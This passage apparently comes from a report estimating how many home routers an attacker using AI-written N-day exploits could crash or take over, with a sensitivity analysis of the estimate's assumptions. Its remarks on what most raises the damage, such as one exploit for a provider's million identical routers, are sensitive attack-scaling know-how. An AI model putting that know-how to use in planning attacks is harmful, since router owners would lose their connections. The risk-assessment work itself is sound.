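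Temporary outages could affect many more devices, because the attacker would not need to take control of a device or brick it. Leaving out the rows for those two steps gives a range of about 6,000 to 400,000 devices, on the generous assumption that every crash interrupts the owner's connection. Even the high figure is less than half the number of customers affected at Deutsche Telekom.

The assumption that an attacker decides to act matters most, because without it the total is zero. Of the percentages in the table, the share of services that are reachable has the widest range. With every other row at its geometric mean, raising that share from 20% to 80% increases the result from about 4,000 devices to 16,000. Varying the assumption about AI and crashes across its range increases the result from about 4,600 to 13,900. Measuring how many of these services outsiders can reach would therefore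 improve the estimate more than another test of exploit writing.

The starting number of devices could affect the result more than any single percentage. It covers eight brands and 54 exploits, so an attacker who used AI to write exploits for many more models could start with far more devices. Starting from the 12.71 million devices that Pan and colleagues estimated would raise the middle result to about 100,000 and the high result to 2.4 million. Both would be overestimates for N-days because many of the flaws in that study were zero-days.

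The percentages are also averages, whereas real losses would be concentrated in particular models. The model with more than 150,000 visible devices could alone account for most of the damage if its exploit gave full control, but most of its owners might notice nothing if the exploit only crashed the settings page. The calculation also largely leaves out routers that internet providers supply under their own names. An attacker with one working exploit for a provider's million identical routers could exceed the high estimate without using AI to adapt it to other models.
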